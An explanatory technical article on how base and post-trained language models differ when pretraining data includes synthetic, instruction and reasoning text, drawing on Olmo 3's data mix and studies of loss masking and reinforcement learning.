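# What distinguishes a base model from a post-trained model once pretraining includes curated and synthetic data

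## What "base model" meant, and what pretraining now contains

A base model is a large language model at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a developer trains a neural network to predict ordinary text. A post-trained model is that network after further training to answer questions, hold a conversation, reason at length or use tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on post-trained models, and most users never use a base model. Researchers study base models to find out what a network learns from text alone, and they also use them as starting points for their own models.

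Base models were easy to distinguish from post-trained models when pretraining data was web text, more or less as people had written it. Developers now also pretrain on instructions, question-answer pairs and long passages of worked reasoning, much of it generated by other language models. A checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training) may therefore be labelled "base" even though it was trained on the kind of data that used to turn a base model into an assistant, and it is no longer obvious what a researcher can infer from the label.

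### The stages of training and their terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. In next-token prediction the training program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights so that this token becomes a little more probable. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

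L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum; a token at one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true or useful. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, build their argument on this. A base model, they write, optimises for "linguistic plausibility" in a purely statistical sense, and where its output happens to be correct, the correctness is incidental to the objective.

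Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens, starting from random weights. Many developers now follow it with a shorter phase, mid-training, which keeps the objective but changes the text. The recipe in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) is typical. Pretraining takes 90 to 95% of the computation and uses mostly web text. Mid-training takes the rest and uses the best of the web pages, some curated sources and synthetic mathematics. Walsh and colleagues took the word "mid-training" from OpenAI and a report on Microsoft's Phi models, and they note that the idea of training in successive stages like these is older than the word.

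Annealing is the final lowering of the learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the weights. In OLMo 2, the rate rises for the first 2,000 steps, falls slowly along a cosine curve, and then falls linearly to zero during mid-training. Because developers tend to change the data when annealing begins, people often use "annealing" and "mid-training" for the same part of a run.

Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is still next-token prediction. Chan and colleagues list how it differs from pretraining. Each example pairs a request with a response the developer would like to see. A chat template, a fixed markup that often uses special tokens, separates the user's turn from the assistant's. A loss mask, a 0 or 1 attached to each token, excludes the request from the loss, so the model learns directly only from predicting the response. Preference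 tuning may follow, in which the model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates the responses it trains on, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Three more terms describe kinds of text that can appear in any training phase. Instruction data is text arranged as a request followed by a fitting response. A widely used example is FLAN, which researchers built by putting existing benchmark datasets into templates. Synthetic data is text that a language model or a program wrote or rewrote. A thinking trace is step-by-step reasoning, nearly always written by a model already trained to reason. A developer can train a model on any of these using plain next-token prediction with the loss on every token.

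### The two-step picture

The word "base" became established through a few pairs of models. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text from a large corpus of web pages, books and encyclopaedia articles. Two years later, it made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 models further, first on demonstrations written by paid contractors, then by reinforcement learning against a second model trained on the contractors' preferences. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI added this extra step because predicting the most likely continuation of a text is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

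The pattern repeated in 2023 with open weights. Meta trained LLaMA on publicly available text, and within weeks university researchers had fine-tuned it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online to create Vicuna.

In both pairs, the earlier model combined four features. It was trained with the loss on every token of every document. People had written nearly all of its training text for purposes unrelated to training an assistant. It came out of the first phase of training. And it continued whatever text a user entered, which might or might not produce a reply. Given a question about the capital of France, such a model could well produce more quiz questions. Chan and colleagues give a subtler example. Good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers and then explain the mistake, so a base model given a page with "Question" and "Answer" on it may properly continue with a wrong option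 and an explanation of why it is wrong.

InstructGPT and Vicuna differed from the base models they were built on in all four respects. Their additional training concentrated on responses, used text meant to teach a way of responding, and came after pretraining, and the resulting models answered prompts. ChatGPT had already written much of Vicuna's training text, but that text was used in post-training, so it didn't conflict with anyone's definition of a base model.

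As long as the four marks occurred together, nobody had to say which of them made a model a base model. A researcher could define the term by the training phase, rely in practice on the text being human-written, check the model's behaviour at a prompt, and mean the same checkpoint each time. Definitions from the past few years still assume that the marks occur together. Chan and colleagues call a model a base model if it has had pretraining, in which they include mid-training, and no post-training. They describe its corpus as unlabelled text and list synthetic datasets among the ordinary ingredients of a pretraining corpus.

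### What goes into Olmo 3 Base

Outsiders cannot check any of this for most current models, because developers publish the weights but not the training data. Olmo 3 is an exception. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released this family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models in late 2025, along with the training text, code and intermediate checkpoints. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training data source by source.

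Ai2 trains the model it calls Olmo 3 Base in three stages. Pretraining covers 5.93 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5.5 trillion for the 32B. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens. Long-context extension then raises the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, using 50 billion training tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B. Ai2 counts everything after that as post-training.

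The pretraining mix looks fairly traditional. It is 76% web pages, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% public code, and most of the rest is mathematical web pages and papers. Ettinger and colleagues kept "task data", such as question-answer pairs and chats, out of this stage because there is too little of it to matter among six trillion tokens, even with models generating more. It also affects benchmark scores so strongly that it would distort their comparisons of other sources. Neither reason concerns keeping a base model free of assistant-like text.

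Even this corpus is heavily curated. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. It then graded those with a small classifier and repeated the best-graded pages up to seven times. The classifier's positive training examples were two collections of chatbot conversations (UltraChat and WildChat), an instruction dataset (OpenHermes-2.5) and plain-language explanations from Reddit. People wrote most of the remaining pages, but a page was more likely to be kept, and to be repeated, if it resembled those examples.

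Mid-training is where the older picture gives way. Grouping the sources in Ettinger and colleagues' list by kind gives the following.

| Kind of text in the mid-training mix | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4 | 32% |
| Public code | 10.0 | 10% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 | 19% |
| Synthetic Python code | 10.0 | 10% |
| Synthetic question-answer pairs | 13.9 | 14% |
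| Thinking traces | 8.3 | 8% |
| Instruction data | 6.1 | 6% |

The five kinds of data that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic total about 57.5 billion tokens, or 58% of the mix. They range from lightly edited human work to text with no human original. Much of the Python is human code that a model tidied and optimised. For the largest set of question-answer pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. For one of the mathematics sets, they took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, generated a hundred new problems in the style of each, and added solutions in Python and conversations discussing those solutions.

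The thinking traces come from nine datasets. For some, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini tasks such as reconstructing a problem from its answer or finding the bug in a program. Other traces are recorded reasoning from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ.

Five billion tokens of the instruction data are FLAN, which OLMo 2 had also used in mid-training. The other 1.1 billion come from the SFT set of Tülu 3, which Ai2 had put together for post-training. Data collected to turn base models into assistants was therefore used to train the next base model. The team removed the chat template and separated the turns with blank lines, after a trial in which the special tokens had appeared in the model's output.

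Ettinger and colleagues say they included instruction data and thinking traces in the base model's training data to lay the groundwork for post-training. They also judged candidate mixes partly by fine-tuning the resulting checkpoints and running the benchmarks they use for finished assistants, so they chose the base model's data partly for how well the model would perform after post-training.

Instruction data and thinking traces total 14.4 billion tokens, which is about 14% of mid-training and 0.24% of the roughly 6.08 trillion tokens the 7B model trained on. The second figure is slightly low because two thirds of the long-context stage reuses the mid-training mix. If Ai2 sampled that mix evenly, the stage adds another 4.8 billion tokens of this material, and the share rises to about 0.3%. For the 32B model, Ai2 ran mid-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the weights.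 Again assuming even sampling, the share is about 0.4% counting one run and nearly 0.7% counting both.

The result also depends on what counts as instruction data, since the data has no sharp boundaries between these categories. The synthetic question-answer pairs are in the form of a request and a response, and including them roughly doubles the total, to 28% of mid-training and about half a percent of all tokens in the 7B model's single run. Many of the mathematics sets consist of problems with worked solutions, and including those would raise the total further.

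The share of unusual tokens is a poor measure of their influence when they all arrive at the end of training, though a few tenths of a percent may still be negligible for some purposes. Mid-training the 7B model on 100 billion tokens, after 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, raised its average score on Ettinger and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8 and its average on code from 19.8 to 31.9. Its score on general-knowledge multiple choice rose much less, from 71.9 to 78.2. These gains came from the whole mix, under a changed learning rate, and the targeted mathematics and code data presumably accounted for much of them. In a separate trial, however, a model trained on an intermediate mix scored lower on every group of benchmarks when the mix lacked its instruction data and thinking traces.

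Ai2 named the model produced by all three stages "Base". Its announcement, *Olmo 3*, presents the model as a foundation for further training and treats reasoning, tool use and instruction following as capabilities to add later. Olmo 3-Think and Olmo 3-Instruct are the post-trained versions. Another variant, RL-Zero, is made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without fine-tuning it first.

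Other developers' proportions can be far from Olmo 3's. The small experimental model in *Closing the Loop* (2026), which passes its input through the same layers several times, was pretrained on 210 billion tokens and then mid-trained on 100 billion, about a third of the total. The largest parts of the mid-training mixture were FLAN, SYNTH and OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of generated mathematics problems with solutions. The model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, rose from 35 to 83 over mid-training. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the earlier checkpoint was given five solved examples in plain text, while the later one was given none and was tested in a chat format. The later test does show that the mid-trained checkpoint could already answer questions in a chat format before any separate post-training.

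The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the training data for Trinity Large, an open model of about 400 billion parameters from the American start-up Arcee AI, contained more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If that figure, which comes from the trade press, is right, the synthetic part alone is larger than the entire Olmo 3 corpus.

In *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), Ai2 still calls all five of its small models "base language models", though the share of training that comes after the initial pretraining stage varies widely among them. Each model goes through the same three stages as Olmo 3, with 100 billion tokens for mid-training and another 100 billion for long-context extension. Those two later stages supply nearly a third of the smallest model's training, because it has only 423 billion tokens of pretraining, but under 4% of the largest model's.

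### Four questions to ask of a checkpoint

For any checkpoint, regardless of who made it or what it is called, we can ask separately about each of the four characteristics that used to occur together.

1. **Training objective.** Which tokens carried the loss? The question covers every update to the weights up to this point: whether it came from predicting all the tokens of a text, from predicting only the responses in it, or from a reward on the model's own output.
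2. **Data provenance.** Who or what produced the training text, from what source, and for what purpose? A forum thread, a model's rewrite of that thread as a quiz, and a dialogue that someone composed to train assistants get three different answers.
3. **Training phase.** Where in the developer's sequence does the checkpoint fall, and on which side of the point at which the developer says that pretraining ends?
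4. **Observable behaviour.** What does the model do with a prompt? It may continue the text as a document, or it may answer as an assistant would, with or without a chat template around the request.

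## Training objective: which tokens carry the loss

If defined by training objective, a base model has learned only by predicting every token of its training text, while a post-trained model has also learned from a loss restricted to responses, or from a reward. Anyone with the training script could apply this definition without reading the data or testing the model, and it fits the usual explanation of what post-training does. Chan and colleagues, for instance, warn against applying findings about reasoning in base models to instruction-tuned ones, because the two "optimize for fundamentally different objectives", although the formulas differ much less than that phrase suggests.

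### The two losses

Leaving out the division by the number of tokens, the pretraining loss is the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token of the text. Supervised fine-tuning multiplies each term of that sum by a loss mask mₜ:

L_SFT = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

*MathShikkha* (2026), a study of fine-tuning small models on mathematics in Bangla, sets mₜ to the usual values, 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. Setting every mₜ to 1 gives the pretraining loss. The model takes the prompt as input in either case, and the mask only removes the penalty for failing to predict it. Masked training still changes how the model processes prompts, because the loss on the response depends on how the model represents the prompt.

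Call the prompt P and the response R. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-probability of a dialogue splits into two parts:

log p(P, R) = log p(P) + log p(R | P)

The last term, with its sign reversed, is the SFT loss. Training on a dialogue without a mask therefore minimises the SFT loss plus the loss on the prompt. The gradients add in the same way, so every unmasked update on a dialogue includes the adjustment that SFT would have made from the same weights.

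Suppose a model's average loss per token is 2.5 on a 40-token prompt and 1.5 on a 10-token response. The prompt has the higher loss here because prompts are usually harder to predict. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* that base models give lower probabilities to prompts than to responses that follow a prompt.

| | Loss on all 50 tokens | Loss on the response only |
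|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | 100 + 15 = 115 | 15 |
| Divided by | 50 | 10 |
| Average loss | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Response's share of the loss | 13% | 100% |
| Weight of each response token | 1/50 | 1/10 |

In an example with 40 question tokens and 10 response tokens, masking the question makes each response token count five times as much in the average loss. This scaling has little effect because Adam and its variants, which developers use for nearly all language-model training, divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by five leaves the step almost unchanged. Removing the question tokens from the average matters more, because without the mask those 40 tokens would also train the model to predict questions.

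In pretraining, the loss is also averaged over text that contains no dialogue. Instruction data made up about 6% of the mid-training mix of Olmo 3 Base. If those dialogues had the same proportions as the example, responses would be 1.2% of the tokens in the loss, and web pages, code and mathematics would supply most of the rest. That would still be 1.2 billion response tokens, which is a lot of instruction tuning. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, count 4.4 million tokens, prompts included, in the dataset that Stanford researchers used to make Alpaca, one of the first fine-tuned versions of LLaMA.

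Two SFT runs with the same mask can still optimise different objectives. Chatterjee and colleagues define the standard loss as an average over all response tokens in the dataset, so a 400-token response counts forty times as much as a 10-token one. If a developer averages within each dialogue first, the two count equally.

### Whether the mask matters

The standard reasons for masking the prompt are that a loss on it wastes training signal on predicting what users write and can lead a model to memorise prompts (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). But masking is not universal. Sebastian Raschka's *pretraining vs finetuning vs instruction finetuning* gives the loss for this stage as next-token loss, "often on response tokens". Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers choose how much the prompt should count. Huerta-Enochian and Ko report that the default was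 0.01, so customers who didn't change it got a model trained with some loss on every token.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko ran the first systematic test of the weight given to prompt tokens in the loss. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three versions of the Alpaca data, using ten prompt weights between 0 and 1, and scored each run on thirteen benchmarks. They found no significant effect on the two datasets whose responses were several times longer than the prompts. They built the third dataset by turning long responses into prompts, and its average response was about a twelfth of the length of its prompt. On this dataset the weight did affect scores, and the fitted optimum was about 0.24. The gain was under two percentage points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. It was around twenty points on the two benchmarks of long answers, where scores kept rising up to a weight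 of 1, the ordinary pretraining loss.

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven small datasets, once with loss on the response only and once with loss on both prompt and response. Including the prompt raised the average score over 18 conventional language tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points on all seven datasets. It helped most when long prompts came with short responses, and when there were few examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 curated dialogues, the model trained with loss on both fitted the training responses slightly worse (a loss of 1.45 against 1.37) but predicted unfamiliar responses better (1.17 against 1.32). They do not propose it as a replacement for the usual practice of computing loss on the response only.

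In the largest study, Chatterjee and colleagues varied the loss weights on the prompt and the response independently, in steps of 0.2. With five models and three datasets, this made 525 fine-tuned models. The conventional setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) was not the best on average in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and equal weights were best in one. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because with 35 weightings to choose from, any particular one would miss first place in all 15 combinations about 65% of the time even if the weights had no effect. Selection also affects the headline gain of 6.55%, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of the 35 weightings on the same benchmarks they then reported. The gain was below 5% in nine combinations but ranged from about 10 to 20% in the other six, which is harder to attribute to selection.

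The studies also disagree about when a loss on the prompt helps. Both 2024 papers link the benefit to short responses. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the optimal prompt weight tends to be higher when responses are longer relative to prompts, but their Spearman correlation of 0.5 comes from three datasets, and 0.5 is the smallest positive value possible with three untied data points. The earlier finding has better support.

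For defining a base model, whether the mask adds a point or two to a benchmark matters less than whether a model can become an assistant without it. The figures of Shi and colleagues settle this. They used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each answer with that of an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 7B won 0.01% of the comparisons before fine-tuning. After training on LIMA with the mask it won 33.06%, and after training on LIMA without it, 32.94%. A thousand dialogues under something very close to the pretraining loss had turned a model that was useless as an assistant into one that answered, and the mask accounted for a tenth of a percentage point. (The unmasked version was not quite the pretraining loss, because Shi and colleagues left the chat template's own tokens out of it.)

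A model can improve at following instructions just by learning to predict them, even when no response counts in the loss. When Chatterjee and colleagues trained models on the prompts alone, the models often did better than their base versions on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. After training on the largest and most varied dataset, they improved on every benchmark except AlpacaEval.

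Masked training can make a model measurably worse at predicting what a user would write. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the probabilities that three models assigned to prompts and responses before and after response-only fine-tuning. The probability of the prompts fell in all three, while the average probability of the responses barely changed in two. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model of human text, but it is one of degree, and giving prompt tokens a small weight in the loss can reverse it.

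Chan and colleagues attribute the change to the training text rather than the loss. They grant that an instruct model is "still mechanically performing next-token prediction". In their view, the text after the assistant marker now always shows a successful response, whereas a textbook may deliberately print a wrong one. This applies equally to instruction data in mid-training, provided that the responses are reliably good and the format distinguishes them from other text.

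Loss masks don't have to follow the boundary between user and assistant. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned three models on answers paired with justifications, and removed the answers from the loss. In all nine comparisons, accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with loss on both parts. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) selects individual tokens to leave out. Leaving out 20% of tokens raised some scores on competition mathematics and left others flat, while leaving out 40% cut accuracy on one test from 46.3% to 35.0%. A developer could also mask parts of the pretraining data, such as page footers and garbled passages. Most people would still call the result a base model, even though its loss didn't cover every token.

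### Instruction tuning from the first token

Pretraining can also use the post-training objective. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) pretrained models without ordinary documents. They describe their models as pretrained from scratch "solely with the instruction-tuning objective", on more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers.

Their pipeline starts with about 18 million real queries from chatbot logs, search engines and forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. A small language model turns each query into a reusable template, such as a question about the effects of some medical condition, by replacing its specific parts with labelled blanks. A second model represents templates and documents as vectors, which the pipeline uses to find templates for which a document could supply both the missing details and the answer. It selects six templates per document,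 matched to different parts of the text. A third model fills in the blanks and writes the answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document. A judge model then grades each question-answer pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline discards anything below 4.

One example starts from an old mailing-list argument about flossing. The template about medical conditions becomes a question about the effects of diabetes, and the answer copies a sentence on gum disease from one of the posts, including its misspellings. Humans therefore wrote most of the wording in the answers, but not in response to the questions it is paired with.

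The controls are good. Patel and colleagues kept the source documents and the number of training tokens the same for every method. If the pairs made from a document came to more tokens than the document itself, they dropped some, which left about three pairs per document. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on a corpus of 23 billion tokens, in four passes, and on another of 300 billion, in one. The comparison models learned from the original documents or from earlier kinds of synthetic rewriting, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, which combines paraphrases, summaries and question-answer pairs. On the larger corpus they repeated the main comparison at two other sizes. These are the accuracies on MixEval, a selection of questions from academic benchmarks:

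| Pretraining text (300 billion tokens) | 300M parameters | 1.8B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 18.5% | 24.0% | 33.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 18.7% | 24.5% | 32.7% |
| FineInstructions | 31.9% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

A 300-million-parameter model trained on FineInstructions nearly equalled a 7-billion-parameter model trained on documents, though it probably knew less. At 1.8 billion parameters, the gains were largest on tasks that require extracting an answer from a given passage (from 13.6% to 38.0% on DROP) or choosing among options (from 28.0% to 45.2% on MMLU). On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the score rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%. But with the 23-billion-token corpus, it rose from 3.2% to 13.2%, so the format may help a model absorb facts when text is scarce. Much of the advantage on the larger corpus probably comes from practice at answering. On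 open-ended questions graded out of 10, models trained on FineInstructions scored 0.4 points higher than those trained on documents at 300 million and 1.8 billion parameters, but 0.1 points lower at 7 billion.

Patel and colleagues did not measure perplexity, the standard score for predicting ordinary documents, but they concede that standard pretraining likely does better on it. They also report that their models consistently write long answers and give short ones a low probability, which makes the models unsuitable for benchmarks that compare the probabilities of answer options.

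Under the definition by objective, the classification of these models depends on whether the instructions counted in the loss, which Patel and colleagues do not state explicitly. Their phrase "conditioning answer generation on each instruction" suggests that the instructions were masked. In that case the models had only SFT, and the definition makes them post-trained even though no earlier training had taken place. If the instructions did count, the models are base models, because they had ordinary next-token training on unusual documents. The answers contribute the same term to the loss either way, and it is hard to believe that the mask would decide whether the models are base or post-trained.

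In a closely related experiment, *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) generated instruction-response pairs from web documents, appended them to the documents, and report computing the loss on all tokens. They did this for a fifth of a 100-billion-token corpus, adding 200 million pairs. A 500-million-parameter model trained on this corpus beat one trained on the raw text on seven of nine benchmarks, by up to 4.5 points, and improved faster in later instruction tuning. Cheng and colleagues call their models "pre-trained base models", which fits the definition even though every pair contributed an SFT term to the loss.

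### Whole-document training after pretraining

Developers also keep using the pretraining loss after pretraining ends. Chatterjee and colleagues describe unmasked instruction tuning as, in effect, continual pretraining, which means resuming next-token prediction on a finished model with new text. Cheng and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, a base model Meta had already released, on biomedical abstracts and financial news. They attached generated pairs to every document, mixed in general instruction data, and again put the loss on all tokens. The average score on five biomedical tasks rose from 53.6 to 61.3, compared with 58.4 for a control run that used the same general instructions and plain abstracts.

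Training on the general instructions without any biomedical documents gave an average of 58.6. The plain abstracts had apparently added nothing to the average, so most of the control run's improvement came from instruction data under the pretraining loss. In finance, the instructions alone (73.3) beat the control run (72.0). All these runs used a base model's training objective, but they began after Meta had finished pretraining, and their effect was partly that of instruction tuning.

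Some developers of diffusion language models use the same objective in fine-tuning as in pretraining. These models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random positions in a text, using the context on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Fine-tuning usually hides tokens only in the response. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that this never trains the model to reconstruct a prompt from a response, though its architecture would allow it. The model in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) does get this training. Its developers join the formatted prompts and responses into one long corpus, cut it into sequences, and hide tokens anywhere, exactly as in pretraining. This stage covers about 25 billion tokens twelve times, for 300 billion in all, which is as much text as Patel and colleagues used for a whole pretraining run.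 The developers call it supervised fine-tuning, but the loss function alone would not distinguish it from pretraining.

### What a reward changes

Reinforcement learning is a better candidate for a change in objective. The model trains on its own responses to raise their expected reward, rather than imitating existing text. Even so, the simplest version is closely related to likelihood training.

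For a prompt x, let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces the response y, and let the reward r(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward is then just the probability of success, q:

q = Σ_y p(y | x) · r(y)

The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of q, the policy gradient, is

∇q = Σ_y p(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log p(y | x)

Incorrect responses drop out, because their reward is 0. Dividing what remains by q turns it into an average over correct responses, in proportion to how often the model produces them:

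∇q = q · (average of ∇log p(y | x) over the model's correct responses)

The expression in brackets is the direction in which SFT on the model's own correct responses, with the prompt masked, would move the weights. Since q is positive, reinforcement learning moves them in the same direction. Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The policy-gradient estimate adds the gradients of those two and divides by eight. Fine-tuning on only the two correct responses adds the same gradients but divides by two, so its step points in the same direction and is four times as long.

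With many prompts, the factor q gives more weight to those the model already solves often. A filter reproduces this weighting if it keeps every passing attempt from a fixed number per prompt, but not if it keeps only one success per prompt.

Most implementations also subtract a baseline from the reward, often the average reward in the batch. If two of eight responses succeed, the baseline is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient, because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own output. But in any single batch, the negative weights push down the probability of the failed responses, whereas ordinary likelihood training never directly lowers the probability of a text in its data.

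The equivalence holds only for a single update from a given set of weights. Over many updates, SFT keeps using the same text, while reinforcement learning uses new responses generated by the updated model. In reinforcement learning, the model can also learn only from responses it produces. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, eight samples will almost always all fail and the estimated gradient will be zero, whereas SFT on a written solution changes the model immediately.

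The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60% of writers continue a sentence one way and 40% another, the best possible model assigns those continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A reward for correct answers doesn't require this match. A model that gives the same correct response every time scores as high as one whose correct responses vary as much as people's do, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety. Many developers preserve some of it by adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

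This distinction doesn't coincide with the one between likelihood and reward. Nothing prevents a developer from using a reward on ordinary text. Imagine a model that may write some private reasoning z before it predicts each next token of a web page, and that earns a reward of 1 when its prediction matches the page. Its expected reward at position t is

Σ_z p(z | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

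which is simply the probability the model gives to the real next token, averaged over its possible reasoning. Training would raise the probability of web text, with no assistant and no instructions involved, so in that respect it would resemble pretraining. But a reward of 1 per match pays best when the model always bets on the likelier continuation, so the 60% option would drift towards certainty. If the developer instead paid out the log-probability of the real token, the best strategy would again be to report 0.6 and 0.4. Both schemes are reinforcement learning on the same documents, and only the one with the logarithm still trains the model to reproduce the statistics of the text.

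Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by defining post-training broadly, as any method whose goal is to make a model follow instructions well. Their definition includes reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model because it has that goal. Defining the term by purpose is reasonable, but a loss function doesn't show a method's purpose. Likewise, if a developer adds a model's correct answers to the next model's pretraining corpus, the loss on them is plain next-token prediction, and a reader would have to know where the answers came from to tell that a grader had selected them.

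## Data provenance: who or what wrote the training text

The loss on a token doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a definition of "base model" might instead use the source of the text. Defined by data provenance, a base model has learned only from text that people wrote for their own purposes, while a post-trained model has also learned from text produced to teach it how to respond. By this definition, the FineInstructions models are not base models, whether or not the instructions counted in the loss, because a chain of language models made their training pairs expressly to teach question answering.

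"Curated and synthetic data" covers at least six kinds of text, and a language model contributes something different to each.

### What a model contributes to each kind of text

In a Reddit thread, someone might ask why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and a baker might reply that starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing.

A quality filter keeps this thread or discards it, and people wrote every word of what it keeps. The model behind the filter contributes only the choice. Let h(x) be the share of text x in everything people have written, and w(x) the number of copies that the filter leaves in the corpus. The student, meaning the model that trains on the result, then learns from a distribution proportional to

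h(x) · w(x)

In Olmo 3's web data, the sampling weight w ranged from 0 to 7, and the classifier that helped set it was trained partly on chatbot conversations. Such a filter can make clear explanations far more common in the corpus than they are on Reddit, but it cannot add text that was not already in the source data.

A model that rewrites the thread keeps the claim about starch but changes the wording. It tends to drop the typos, the jokes and the commenter who disagreed with the baker, and to substitute its own vocabulary and paragraph structure. A model that generates question-answer pairs from the thread also determines which fact gets a question and what counts as the answer, even when it copies most of the answer from the source, as the FineInstructions pipeline required.

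A reused SFT set carries over the traits of its responses. FLAN's answers are mostly short and impersonal, while a chatbot's answers include its tone, layout and refusals. In a thinking trace about the thread, a model would work through the baker's claim, perhaps test it on another food, and correct itself along the way. Reinforcement learning made reasoning models check and backtrack more often because these habits led to correct answers more often, and the traces preserve them.

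Assistant transcripts can enter a corpus without the developer deciding to include them. When someone posts a chatbot conversation online, a crawler may collect the page, including the alternating turns and sometimes the assistant's name.

### How a student learns its teacher's post-training

When a post-trained model writes pretraining text, some effects of its post-training can carry over to the model trained on that text. The quiz questions in Olmo 3's mid-training data illustrate how this happens.

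1. People post a question on Reddit, and others comment on it.
2. Ai2 gives the thread to GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI has already post-trained to follow instructions, and asks for multiple-choice questions.
3. GPT-4o mini writes the items. For the bread thread it might ask why refrigeration speeds up staling, take the correct option from the baker's comment and invent three plausible wrong ones.
4. The items go into the mid-training mix as plain text, without the request that produced them.
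5. Olmo 3 trains on them by next-token prediction, with the loss on every token.

Olmo 3 is not trained on the demonstrations or rewards that OpenAI used to post-train the teacher model, but training on the teacher's text still moves it towards the behavior they produced. Suppose the teacher produces text y with probability q(y). The pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, so the best possible student of the teacher's text reproduces q, including all the changes post-training made to it.

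Reinforcement learning has a simple effect on q when the developer penalises movement away from the starting model. If p₀ is the starting model, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the optimum is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model checks its work in 20% of its solutions, checked solutions earn a reward of 1 and unchecked ones 0, and β is 0.5. After training, the model checks its work in 65% of solutions. A student pretrained on those solutions then sees checking in 65% of them, and learns to produce it at that rate without ever receiving a reward.

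The formula for reinforcement learning, like the one for filtering, multiplies an existing distribution by a weight for each text. But reinforcement learning weights text generated by a model rather than text written by people.

This kind of transfer is limited because a student with finite data and capacity only approximates q, and because the teacher shows only the behaviour its task calls for. When GPT-4o mini writes quiz questions, it does not greet anyone, refuse a request or hold a conversation, so a student trained on those questions can learn a good deal about tests but very little about chatting.

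The effect of synthetic text also depends on which model writes it. For *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, to write instruction-response pairs about a given passage, computing the loss only on the pairs. The examples came from existing datasets such as SQuAD and HotpotQA, in which people had written questions about encyclopaedia articles. The generator produced about five pairs per web document, averaging some 52 tokens each. In a second round, it received documents and pairs from the first round as examples, so that some training texts would contain several instances of the same task. The two rounds covered 40 million documents and yielded about 10 billion tokens of pairs. The process used no chatbot or preference tuning. The pairs are as synthetic as those written by GPT-4o mini, but a model trained on them learns the conventions of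 reading-comprehension tests rather than those of an assistant.

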